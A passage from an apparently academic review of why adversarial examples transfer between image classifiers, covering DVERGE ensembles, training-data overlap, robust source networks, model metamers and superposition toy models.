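| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

DVERGE lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, far less than adversarial training did. Accurate networks can therefore learn from the same data without sharing most of their weaknesses, so dataset statistics alone don't guarantee that attacks will transfer. Nakkiran had already shown that an attacker can build attacks that don't transfer between ordinary networks. DVERGE instead changed the networks, so that even ordinary attacks mostly failed to transfer.

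This result is compatible with attributing transfer to the data. If CIFAR-10 contains more non-robust features than a network needs, DVERGE may spread them among the members of the ensemble, as Yang and colleagues describe it. On this view, ordinary training leads networks to learn many of the same features, and DVERGE overrides that tendency.

Two other DVERGE results suggest that the number of available patterns is limited. In one ensemble of five networks, 79% of the attacks built on the second network still fooled the fourth. When the attacker trained separate DVERGE ensembles and built the attacks on those, the accuracy of the three-network ensemble fell to 23.8%, compared with 51.0% when the attacks came from ordinary networks. Ensembles trained separately to spread out their weaknesses apparently developed some of the same ones. However, attacks from slightly robust networks tend to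 transfer better, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

Margins are a more serious problem for this kind of experiment, because the training may change a network's features and also move its decision boundary farther from the images. Suppose a linear target's boundary is 1 unit from an image, and the cosine between the source's and the target's weights is 0.4. An attack built directly on the target needs a step of 1 unit, and a transferred one needs 1/0.4, or 2.5 units. With a budget of 3 units, both succeed. If training moves the boundary to 2 units, the direct attack still succeeds, but the transferred one now needs 5 units and fails, even though the two models are as well aligned as before.

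Something like this probably contributed to DVERGE's results. Its ensemble withstood 37.4% of direct attacks with a cap of 0.01, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary ensemble, and the individual networks also became more robust. But margins are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues applied the method only to deep layers, attacks transferred between the networks less often than when they applied it only to shallow layers, even though the shallow version made each network more robust.

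DVERGE is also weaker evidence about internal features than the correlation penalty, because it trains networks on one another's adversarial examples. It shows that transfer can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't identify what change inside the networks removed it.

### Different samples, datasets and labels

Ilyas and colleagues predicted that networks trained on separate samples from the same distribution would learn similar non-robust features, since the features belong to the distribution and not to particular images. Szegedy and colleagues' test with disjoint halves of MNIST only partly supports this prediction, because attacks transferred much less between networks trained on different halves than between networks trained on the same half.

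Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap in training data more gradually. The source and target had the same architecture, and each trained on half of the original dataset, so the amount of data stayed constant. The two halves shared anywhere from none to all of their images. They also varied how many classes the networks had in common.

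Greater overlap in training images did not reliably make attacks more successful, and the pattern differed between datasets. This does not fit well with the idea that transfer depends mainly on the models sharing training images. It is compatible with the prediction of Ilyas and colleagues, but such an irregular result is weak support for any account.

Some of the irregularity came from the attack. A perturbation may fool the source through an easy change, such as from one dog breed to another, which is useless against a target that has no label for the second breed. Richards and colleagues hid randomly chosen classes from the source while building the attack and averaged the resulting perturbations. Attack success then followed a more predictable pattern.

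Changing the whole dataset can have a much larger effect. In a conference abstract, Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe a test on network intrusion detection systems. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of two standard collections of traffic records, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. Both types of model combine many decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so they built the attacks with a method that needs only a model's answers.

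The share of attacks that transferred was 89% to 100% between models trained on the same collection and 5% to 44% between models trained on different collections, although all the models used the same ten measurements of the traffic. Patil and colleagues attribute the drop to the data, because the records in the two collections occupied largely separate regions of the space that those measurements define.

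Tree models have no hidden layers, so shared directions in their activations can't explain the high transfer rates within a collection. Similar functions learned from the same regularities would be enough to explain them. The low rates between collections are harder to interpret, because the collections differ in many ways and each model received records unlike its training data. For example, if a model classifies most unfamiliar traffic as an intrusion, it will also flag an intrusion altered so that another model classifies it as harmless, regardless of which patterns the two models share. To interpret the low rates, one would need to know how each model classified the other collection's records before the attack.

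Unfamiliar inputs can make attacks much less successful even when the models share the same training data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of faked faces on one collection of videos. Multi-step attacks on images from that collection fooled the detector they were built on 99.6% of the time and the other detectors 89.8% of the time. On images from a second collection, which none of the detectors had trained on, the rates were 65.1% and 66.7%. The paper's term for these results, "cross-dataset", refers to the change of images and not to a difference in training data between the source and target.

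In the same study, training the detectors on multi-step attacks built on several designs cut the average transfer rate from 68.7% to 14.4% on the familiar collection, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on the unfamiliar one. Yang and colleagues tested DVERGE only on CIFAR-10, so the different weaknesses they produced may also be specific to one kind of image.

Some transfer remains even when the two models share no labels, as the attacks built on an X-ray classifier suggested. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, made targeted attacks work in this situation. They first matched the source's classes to the target's. To make the target give a chosen label, they then pushed the image's representation in the source towards a closely related source class.

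Such a perturbation carries something that both models associate with related kinds of object, although they learned from different images with different labels. Different datasets can still share many statistics, because photographs of similar objects have similar textures and shapes. The result therefore shows that transfer doesn't require a shared dataset, but it may still require shared regularities in the data.

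### The same wrong answer or a different one

Most of these transfer rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they are weaker evidence of a shared feature than targeted transfer. A perturbation may only weaken the evidence for the correct class, and the target model's new answer then depends on which decision boundary is closest. Only the same wrong answer from both models suggests that they treat the perturbation as evidence for the same class.

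Waseda and colleagues therefore divided transferred attacks into *same mistakes*, where the target gives the same wrong answer as the source, and *different mistakes*, where it gives another wrong answer. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the source misclassified afterwards. They varied the similarity of the models by changing their architectures and starting weights, and by using earlier versions of the source as targets.

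When attacks transferred, the second model made the same mistake as the first in most cases. In one test, a ResNet-18 was attacked on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with randomly chosen target classes, and the altered images were then given to a VGG-16. The VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 on 426 images and a different one on 250. The two models therefore agreed on 63% of these mistakes, compared with 11% if the VGG-16 had picked evenly among the nine wrong classes. Because the targets were random, natural resemblance between particular classes explains less of this agreement than it would for untargeted attacks.

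They then built the attacks on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, which favours patterns that both designs use. The VGG-16 now made the same mistake more often (842 times) and a different mistake less often (216 times), although the attacks fooled the ResNet-18 less often. This fits the idea that different architectures share some non-robust features and that each also has some of its own.

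Across the tests, the rate of same mistakes and the overall transfer rate had a correlation above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because same mistakes make up most of the overall transfer rate. The correlation between the rate of same mistakes and the distance between the models' decision boundaries is more informative. It was stronger than −0.90, with same mistakes becoming more common as the boundaries got closer together.

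Even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial example. Waseda and colleagues trained two networks on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The networks had the same design and starting weights, so they differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. About 20% of the targeted one-step attacks that fooled one network made the other give a different wrong answer. Larger perturbations increased the number of shared mistakes but didn't reduce the number of different ones.

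Waseda and colleagues proposed that such networks respond to the same non-robust features but weight them differently. To test this, they perturbed images so that a ResNet-18 gave one random wrong answer and a VGG-16 gave another. They labelled the images with one of the two answers, trained new networks on them, and tested these networks on ordinary photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their relabelling experiment.

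| Labels of the altered CIFAR-10 images | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| The ResNet-18's wrong answers | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| The VGG-16's wrong answers | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Three of the four results support the explanation, since they exceed the 10% that guessing would give. In the fourth, a ResNet-18 learned nothing from the patterns that had misled the VGG-16, although another VGG-16 learned a great deal from them. Perhaps only VGG networks use those patterns, but a failed training run could produce the same figure. The targets were also random, so robust features may have leaked into the labels here too. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether some mistakes have another cause.

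### Crossing the two factors

It would be better to train pairs of networks under all four combinations in the table below, because changing one factor at a time doesn't show how data and features interact.

| Training data | Internal features | Transfer if only the data matter | Transfer if only the features matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | High | High |
| Same | Forced apart | High | Low |
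| Different | Forced together | Low | High |
| Different | Forced apart | Low | Low |

Wiedeman and Wang tested the second combination and found reduced transfer. The third is the most informative, because it would show whether shared features are enough for transfer when the training data differ. Researchers could create it by reversing the correlation penalty, so that it rewards two networks for responding alike to a common set of unlabelled images.

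The experiment would also need to match the networks' accuracy and how far inputs lie from their decision boundaries, or at least set each attack's perturbation budget in proportion to that distance in the target network. It should measure how often the networks make the same mistake under attacks with randomly chosen target classes, and the two datasets should differ in as few statistics as possible.

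It's unclear whether anyone has run the full design, which varies the features and the data separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer between toy networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangement of features converged. But correlations in the data shaped that arrangement, so the features and the data changed together.

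Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) may have run the closest experiment, in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They varied the data source, network architecture and class balance in combination. They collected photographs for three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, once through Bing and once through Google, then trained 72 networks of three architectures and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks worked far better between networks of the same architecture, whether or not the photographs came from the same search engine. Most attacks nearly always failed between different architectures.

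This looks like the opposite of what Patil and colleagues found, where the dataset mattered a great deal and the type of model very little, but the two studies changed these factors by very different amounts. Alecci and colleagues' cat pictures from Bing look much like those from Google, while Patil and colleagues' two collections of network traffic barely overlapped. A random forest is also much closer to an XGBoost model than AlexNet is to a ResNet. In addition, Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones. If two networks of the same design started from the same pretrained weights, they already shared features before training on the new photographs, and the apparent effect of architecture is partly due to those weights.

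Their changes to class balance come closer to changing a single statistic, since they only removed images of one class. When men made up 20% of the training images in a gender classification task, attacks easily made classifiers label men as women but hardly ever women as men. The simplest explanation is that the imbalance moved the decision boundary closer to the rarer class, which would change the transfer rate even if the networks' features stayed the same.

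## Transfer from slightly robust networks

Although training networks to differ makes attacks transfer less, attacks fool other networks more often when the source network has had mild adversarial training, which makes it resist tiny perturbations. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, concluded that such a source relies on features that many other networks also use.

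Part of the evidence comes from targeted attacks, which are a stricter test than untargeted ones because they succeed only if the second network outputs the label the attacker chose.

However, an attack may be able to change a network's label to "frog" by moving only a few easily disturbed activations with large weights, because the network computes its "frog" score as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. Springer and colleagues also built *representation-targeted attacks*, which try to reproduce that layer's whole response to another image (2,048 activations in a ResNet-50). If such an attack also works on a second network, the two networks must respond to the perturbation similarly in many respects.

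### Targeted attacks

All the sources were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They differed in the length of the perturbations they had been trained to resist, from 0 for the ordinary network to 5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks could change each value by 16 steps, so they could be more than 200 times as long as a perturbation of length 0.1.

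Springer and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and assigned each a random wrong class as its target. The table shows how often other networks chose the target class when the attack maximized the source network's raw score for that class. CLIP is transformer-based, like ViT, but it was trained to match images with captions, without ImageNet's labels.

| Target network | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
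|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks on convolutional networks succeeded most often when the source had trained at about 0.1. A more robust source worked better against ViT and CLIP. Attacks from the ordinary source failed against strongly robust targets, and success against those targets rose with the source's robustness.

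Springer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the features each source network uses. An attack on an ordinary network may exploit a few very fragile features that other networks lack, while an attack on a slightly robust network has to change a broader range of features. Transfer declines when the source is strongly robust, because it ignores many fragile features that ordinary targets use and attacks on it leave those features unchanged.

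The peak depends on the attack as well as on the networks, so it isn't always at 0.1. When the attacks used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the source trained at 1 beat the source trained at 0.1 against six of the eight convolutional networks.

Ordinary networks also have more in common than the table suggests. Springer and colleagues inferred from the low success rates on transformers that ordinary convolutional networks and transformers learn largely different features. But in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adversarial examples made with the L2T method succeeded far more often on both VGG-16 and a ViT, although they were also made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same per-pixel cap. The earlier attacks evidently failed in part because they were weaker.

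### Matching a whole representation

For the representation-targeted attacks, Springer and colleagues took a starting image y and a target image x from different classes. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖F(x) − F(y + δ)‖

where F is the source's last hidden layer and no pixel value may change by more than 16/255. They used 10 target images and 990 starting images, which gave 9,900 altered images for each source. They then showed x and the altered image to another network and measured the cosine between its two representations. A cosine of 1 would mean that both point in the same direction.

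| Network in which the match was measured | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 | Source trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

In all twelve networks tested, the match improved with slight robustness and then got worse, peaking at roughly the same levels of robustness as the targeted attacks did. Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks may share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares many with each of them. In their 2021 workshop paper, *Uncovering Universal Features*, they suggested that studying one slightly robust network may give insight into every ordinary network trained on the same kind of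 data.

This is more direct evidence of shared internal features than a transfer rate, because it measures the second network's activations. But the size of the cosines is hard to interpret. CLIP's cosine was 0.529 even for the ordinary source, whose targeted attacks almost never fooled it, so CLIP probably represents even unrelated photographs as fairly similar. ViT's cosine never exceeded 0.206, which is far from a match. The drop for very robust sources may occur simply because they are harder to manipulate, so the altered image may not match x well even in the source's own representation. Because every source was a ResNet-50, the results don't show whether slightly robust networks of other designs would do as well.

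### Smoothness as a rival explanation

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak without assuming a set of universal features. They measured a source's *smoothness*, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes, and how closely its gradient aligns with the target's. Sources trained to resist larger perturbations were steadily smoother, but their gradients aligned steadily less with those of ordinary targets. Attacks transferred best from sources trained against small perturbations, where the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment.

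Smoothness helps because an attack is less likely to get stuck at a peak that only the source has, which is the reason Miller and Vosoughi gave for partly trained sources. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also made sources smoother without adversarial training, by penalizing large gradients with respect to the pixels and by using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Attacks from sources trained with both techniques transferred better than attacks from existing methods.

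So adversarial training isn't necessary for the effect, and the falling alignment is some evidence against the claim that a slightly robust network has more in common with ordinary ones. But the two explanations are compatible. Crawford and colleagues found that SAM removed many weaknesses peculiar to one network while leaving data features about as easy to attack. A smoother source network may have fewer such weaknesses, so an attack on it has to use patterns that other networks also respond to. Smoothness would then explain how the attack finds those patterns, but not why other networks respond to them with the same label.

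Evidence on whether more robustness helps transfer is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reported consistently better transfer from adversarially trained sources and attributed it to general, meaningful features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and found correlations between robustness and transfer ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. It concluded that robustness doesn't matter much. This doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, a correlation can miss transfer that rises and then falls as robustness increases, and all the models already had defences.

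### Do robust networks become alike?

If robustness leads networks towards universal features, robust networks of different designs should resemble one another. Comparing their responses to ordinary photographs can overstate how similar they are. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, illustrates this with two imaginary networks, one that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the networks respond alike even though they use different features.

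Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, tried to separate such features by *image inversion*. Ilyas and colleagues had used this method to alter an unrelated image until its representation in a network's last hidden layer matched that of a photograph. If the starting image shows a toucan and the photograph shows a cat, a network that relies on tails would in principle produce a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that relies on ears would not respond to the tail.

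Jones and colleagues compared nine network designs trained on ImageNet using CKA, which scores how alike two networks' representations are from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on inverted images. Similarity between designs rose with robustness. They proposed a modified universality hypothesis, which holds that networks of different designs converge on similar features if training constrains them enough.

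In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) confirmed part of this. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets and all four measures they tried. On ordinary images, it rose consistently for full ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The networks' answers to ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Some of this drop is expected, because robust networks make more mistakes, and different networks can make different ones. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, agreement rose even though accuracy fell. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the final layers used representations that were already similar.

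In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared which pixels an attacker can exploit in four ordinary and four robust ImageNet classifiers, with two convolutional and two transformer-based classifiers in each group. For each image, they marked every pixel value as +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether raising it would noticeably increase the loss, noticeably decrease it, or do neither. The cosine similarity between two classifiers' maps of these marks was near zero if at least one classifier was ordinary, and consistently positive if both were robust.

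Transfer was still modest. With perturbations capped at 4/255, plain untargeted attacks built on one robust classifier fooled another on 1.4% to 13.6% of images, about 10% to 32% as often as attacks built directly on the target. These low rates give limited support to the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, at least for classifiers.

Attacks can also transfer where the maps show almost no alignment. With perturbations capped at 16/255, plain attacks built on a robust Swin transformer fooled the four ordinary classifiers on 68.0% to 95.6% of images. The size of the perturbation may explain this, as with Liu and colleagues' attacks, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that distortion alone may explain some of the success. Attacks built on ordinary networks barely affected robust ones. This asymmetry fits the uneven overlap that Jones and colleagues found between the representations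 of robust and ordinary networks.

### Inputs that only one network treats as equivalent

Adversarial examples test whether two networks respond to the same changes. Networks that use the same features should also ignore the same changes, but this is harder to test with small perturbations.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They used *model metamers*, which are inputs that differ from a natural image or sound but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started with white noise and adjusted it until its activations nearly matched those of the natural input. They kept it only if the match was far better than chance and the network gave both inputs the same label. They then had other networks and people classify it.

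Metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50 often looked like noise. People scored close to chance when sorting late-stage metamers from ordinary networks into 16 categories, and other networks generally failed to recognize the ResNet-50's metamers too. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. An ordinary network therefore treats as equivalent many inputs that other networks tell apart, even when all the networks classify natural photographs well.

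Successful attack transfer shows that two networks respond to some of the same features, but the overlap may be small. For example, if one network detects cats by their ears and another by both ears and tails, an attack that adds ears may mislead both. But a cat metamer from the first network needn't have a tail, so the second may not recognize it as a cat.

Both people and other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't help people as much, so noisier images alone don't explain the benefit. Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training removes some of the peculiar ways a network treats different inputs as equivalent. If it had mainly added new peculiarities, other networks would not have recognized the metamers better.

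Robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognized the metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognized metamers much better from the one designed to avoid *aliasing*, the false patterns that appear when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it first. Metamers from that network's middle stages also transferred better to other networks. So a design change can make a network less idiosyncratic without adversarial training.

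### Shared features or a common bias

Robust networks may resemble one another because robustness reveals features that all networks share, or because adversarial training itself makes them similar. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes robust training as a way to impose preferences on what a network learns. On that view, two robust networks are similar partly because both were trained to be robust.

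Nanda, Speicher and colleagues provide the most useful comparison in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They used pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. Much as Feather and colleagues did, they turned random noise into inputs that one network represented almost exactly like real images. They then used CKA to measure how similarly the second network represented these inputs and the real images.

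| Network used to make the inputs | Network tested on them | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Another ordinary | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Adversarially trained | Another adversarially trained | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.51 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.41 |

An ordinary network handled a robust network's inputs slightly worse than another ordinary network's. If adversarial training only removed peculiarities and left the features common to all networks, the ordinary network should have handled the robust network's inputs at least as well. The very high score for two robust networks must therefore partly reflect something that adversarial training added or favoured.

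The choice of robust training method mattered too. Networks trained with standard adversarial training or one of two variants, TRADES and MART, were similarly accurate and robust, but most pairs trained by different methods scored only around 0.5. Robustness evidently doesn't lead to a single set of features. Even two networks trained by the same method scored below 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues searched for inputs on which the networks would differ.

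But a common bias from adversarial training can't explain everything. Springer and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, which had no such training, and people recognized Feather and colleagues' metamers. The attacks must have used patterns that the ordinary networks already responded to, whatever slight robustness changed in the source network. Jones and colleagues also report that making a network more robust increased its similarity to networks at every level of robustness, including ordinary ones. That conflicts with the scores above, perhaps because Jones and colleagues compared different designs on ImageNet, while Nanda and colleagues' ordinary networks shared a design and so had more in common from the start.

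The degree of robustness may explain more of the conflict. Nanda and colleagues trained networks to resist changes of length 1 in CIFAR-10's small images. Per pixel value, that is about 70 times the training level of 0.1 that worked best for Springer and colleagues on convolutional networks. Slight training may mostly remove weaknesses specific to one network, while strong training also adds biases of its own. This would explain why adversarial examples from very robust networks transfer worse to ordinary networks and better to robust ones. Repeating Nanda and colleagues' comparison at very low levels of robustness would test this. If slight training mainly reveals shared features, ordinary networks should handle inputs made using a slightly robust network better than inputs made using one another, whichever method made that network robust.

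## Superposition as a cause of transfer

Adversarial training may also change how tightly a network packs its features. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so when it encodes more features than that, which is called superposition, their directions have to overlap. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are rarely present together. The drawback is *interference*, in which the presence of one feature also shifts the value the network computes for every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

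*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked interference between features to adversarial examples. In small networks trained to compress and reconstruct lists of features, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper also suggested that attacks might transfer between networks if networks arrange their features largely according to which ones occur together.

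### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose a network must identify the largest of four numbers after squeezing them into two dimensions. It represents the first number as an arrow pointing right, the second up, the third left and the fourth down, with each arrow as long as its number. It adds the arrows together and reads each number back by measuring how far the total extends in that number's direction. Because left is the opposite of right, the readout for the first number is the first number minus the third. Likewise, the readout for the second is the second minus the fourth.

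An attacker who wants the network to answer "second" can lower the first number and raise the second. The attacker can also raise the third, which lowers the readout for the first, and lower the fourth, which raises the readout for the second. Changing each number by 0.06 is enough to make the network answer "second".

| Number | Direction | Value before | Readout before | Value after | Readout after |
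|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Second | Up | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Third | Left | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.16 | −0.78 |
| Fourth | Down | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.04 | −0.82 |

The network now answers "second", although the first number is still the largest. In four dimensions each number could have its own direction, and the attacker would have to make the second number larger than the first.

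Now take another network that swaps the directions of the third and fourth numbers. Before the attack, its readouts for the first two numbers are also 0.90 and 0.70. The attack leaves these readouts unchanged, because the changes to the third and fourth numbers cancel the changes to the first and second. Both networks encode the same four features and answer correctly on the original input, but the attack doesn't transfer because different features overlap in each network. So two networks may share all their features even when an attack fails to transfer between them.

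### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues used a larger version of this task. Each input consists of k groups of numbers, most of them zero, and the network must identify the group with the largest sum. One layer compresses the input into m dimensions, where m is smaller than k, and a second layer turns the result into a score for each group. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing which group has the largest sum.

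For a perturbation of fixed total length, the best way to move the answer from group a to group b is to change each input number i by an amount δᵢ that follows this rule:

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (v_b − v_a)

Here vᵢ is the direction the network gives to number i, and v_a and v_b are the directions of the two groups. The gap between the two groups' scores is the dot product of the compressed input with v_b − v_a. Changing number i by δᵢ moves the compressed input by δᵢvᵢ, so it changes the gap by δᵢ times vᵢ · (v_b − v_a). The best attack changes each number in proportion to its effect on the gap. In the four-number example the effects are −1, +1, +1 and −1, which gives the attack in the table. The formula assumes that the second layer reads features along the same directions the first layer wrote them in, which was true of the trained networks.

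Stevinson and colleagues then ran ordinary gradient attacks and compared them with the formula. The average cosine similarity between the attacks they found and those the formula predicted was 0.97 for 6 groups in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 groups in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 groups in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, it was about zero.

A gradient attack should closely match the formula with or without superposition, because the network is linear up to its scores, which makes the formula the gradient of the gap between two scores. Researchers who independently repeated the toy experiments in 2026 found that attacks on networks without superposition also matched the formula, but failed. They also found that, in the smallest networks, random perturbations that happened to succeed had a cosine of 0.64 with the predicted attack, so a random direction with a cosine of zero is too easy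 a comparison there.

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the networks had as many dimensions as groups. When they kept one group's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other groups did not change that group's numbers. In the replication, networks with two dimensions still gave the right answer under attack on 100% of inputs when there were two groups, 79.5% with four, 50.4% with six and 18.7% with eight.

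### Correlated data and shared arrangements

If attacks depend on which features overlap, they should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to vary how networks arranged their features. In one condition, the groups were active independently. In another, each group tended to be active with a partner. In the most constrained condition, the groups formed a circle and neighbours were often active together.

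In each condition, they trained networks from different random starting weights. To compare two networks, they computed the cosine between every pair of features within each network, then correlated the two sets of cosines. The table combines results from their 2026 paper, which averaged transfer over 45 pairs of networks, with results from a 2025 preprint of the same work, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

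| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of arrangement (2025) | Transfer rate (2025) | Transfer rate (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Groups linked in pairs | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| Groups linked in a circle | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

With uncorrelated data, many arrangements work equally well, so each network learns its own. Correlations make some overlaps worse than others, which leaves fewer good arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues explain the result by arguing that networks keep features apart if they often occur together. In the replication, similarity and transfer also rose with correlation, but the directions of such features tilted towards each other, and merged when the network had too few dimensions. So the data constrain the arrangement, though not always in the way Stevinson and colleagues describe.

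In these networks, dataset statistics and internal features both help explain transfer, as different steps in one causal chain. Correlations in the data shape which features overlap, the overlaps determine which perturbations work, and networks with the same overlaps are vulnerable to the same perturbations. In the uncorrelated condition, both networks learned the same task from the same kind of data and encoded the same features, but the features overlapped differently, so only 5% of attacks transferred.

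The chain also differs from the account based on non-robust features, because the attack can use numbers that carry no information about either of the two groups and matter only because of how the network packed them.

The experiment changes only the data, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in transfer comes from the arrangement of features. Networks trained on the circular data were a few percentage points less accurate. Neighbouring groups were also often active together, which may have put more inputs close to a decision boundary in every network. A cleaner test would keep the correlations fixed and check whether attacks transfer better between networks whose arrangements happen to be more alike. The condition with linked pairs would suit this test because the similarity of arrangements varied widely from one pair of networks to another.

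### Sharing attacks without sharing axes

Two networks can be vulnerable to the same attacks even if none of their feature directions match. In the four-number example, rotating the page by 90 degrees changes every direction, but the first number is still opposite the third and the second is still opposite the fourth, so the same attack still works.

To prove this in general, Stevinson and colleagues replace every direction vᵢ with Qvᵢ, where Q is a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so

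(Qvᵢ) · (Qv_b − Qv_a) = vᵢ · (v_b − v_a)

and the best attack between any two groups stays the same. The second layer has to rotate with the first, since otherwise it would read the features along the wrong directions.

Transfer can therefore be a sign of shared geometry, meaning the same angles between features, but it can't show that two networks have matching neurons or axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposed this looser standard of sameness for language models. A perturbation added directly to the activations would transfer less easily, because the same vector would point at different features in the rotated network.

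The proof also shows a limit of the toy model. When both layers rotate together, the rotations cancel and the two networks compute exactly the same function. The angles between features determine the function in a linear network of this kind, so the experiment can't distinguish shared geometry from similar functions. Geometry still helps explain why separately trained networks respond similarly to combinations of features that hardly ever occur in training.

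### A vision transformer with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues (2026) next looked for the same pattern in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They froze each trained network and replaced its last layer with a narrow linear bottleneck, which forced the ten classes into as few as two dimensions. The overlap between the classes' directions had a correlation of 0.89 with the structure of attacks when the bottleneck was narrow, but the correlation fell to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar patterns of overlap, and related classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together.

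The 2026 paper has no transfer rates for these transformers, but the 2025 preprint does. The table gives averages over networks with different random starting weights. The caps limit how much each pixel value can change.

| Width of bottleneck | Accuracy on ordinary images | Share of that accuracy kept under attack, cap 0.01 | Transfer rate, cap 0.01 | Transfer rate, cap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
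| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 42.1% | 25.4% |

Attacks generally transferred more often when the bottleneck was narrower, as the superposition account predicts. But 25% to 42% of attacks still transferred when the bottleneck had ten dimensions, which is enough to represent ten classes without overlap. Something earlier in the network must explain those transfers. It could be superposition, but nobody knows the true features in those layers.

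Most of the vulnerability came from something other than superposition. With perturbations capped at 0.05, networks with the widest bottleneck kept only 10.5% of their ordinary accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the narrowest. The networks with two dimensions also misclassified 46% of ordinary images, which may have inflated their transfer rates.

The shared arrangement disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues used a stronger network, a transformer pretrained on about 14 million photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and the order of the classes in the bottleneck varied from run to run. They suggest that weaker networks place classes together when they often confuse them, and that nothing favors a particular order in a network that makes almost no mistakes. Measuring transfer between these stronger networks would be a good test of whether the shared arrangement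 causes transfer. If attacks still transferred well despite the different arrangements, the geometry of the bottleneck would matter little.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

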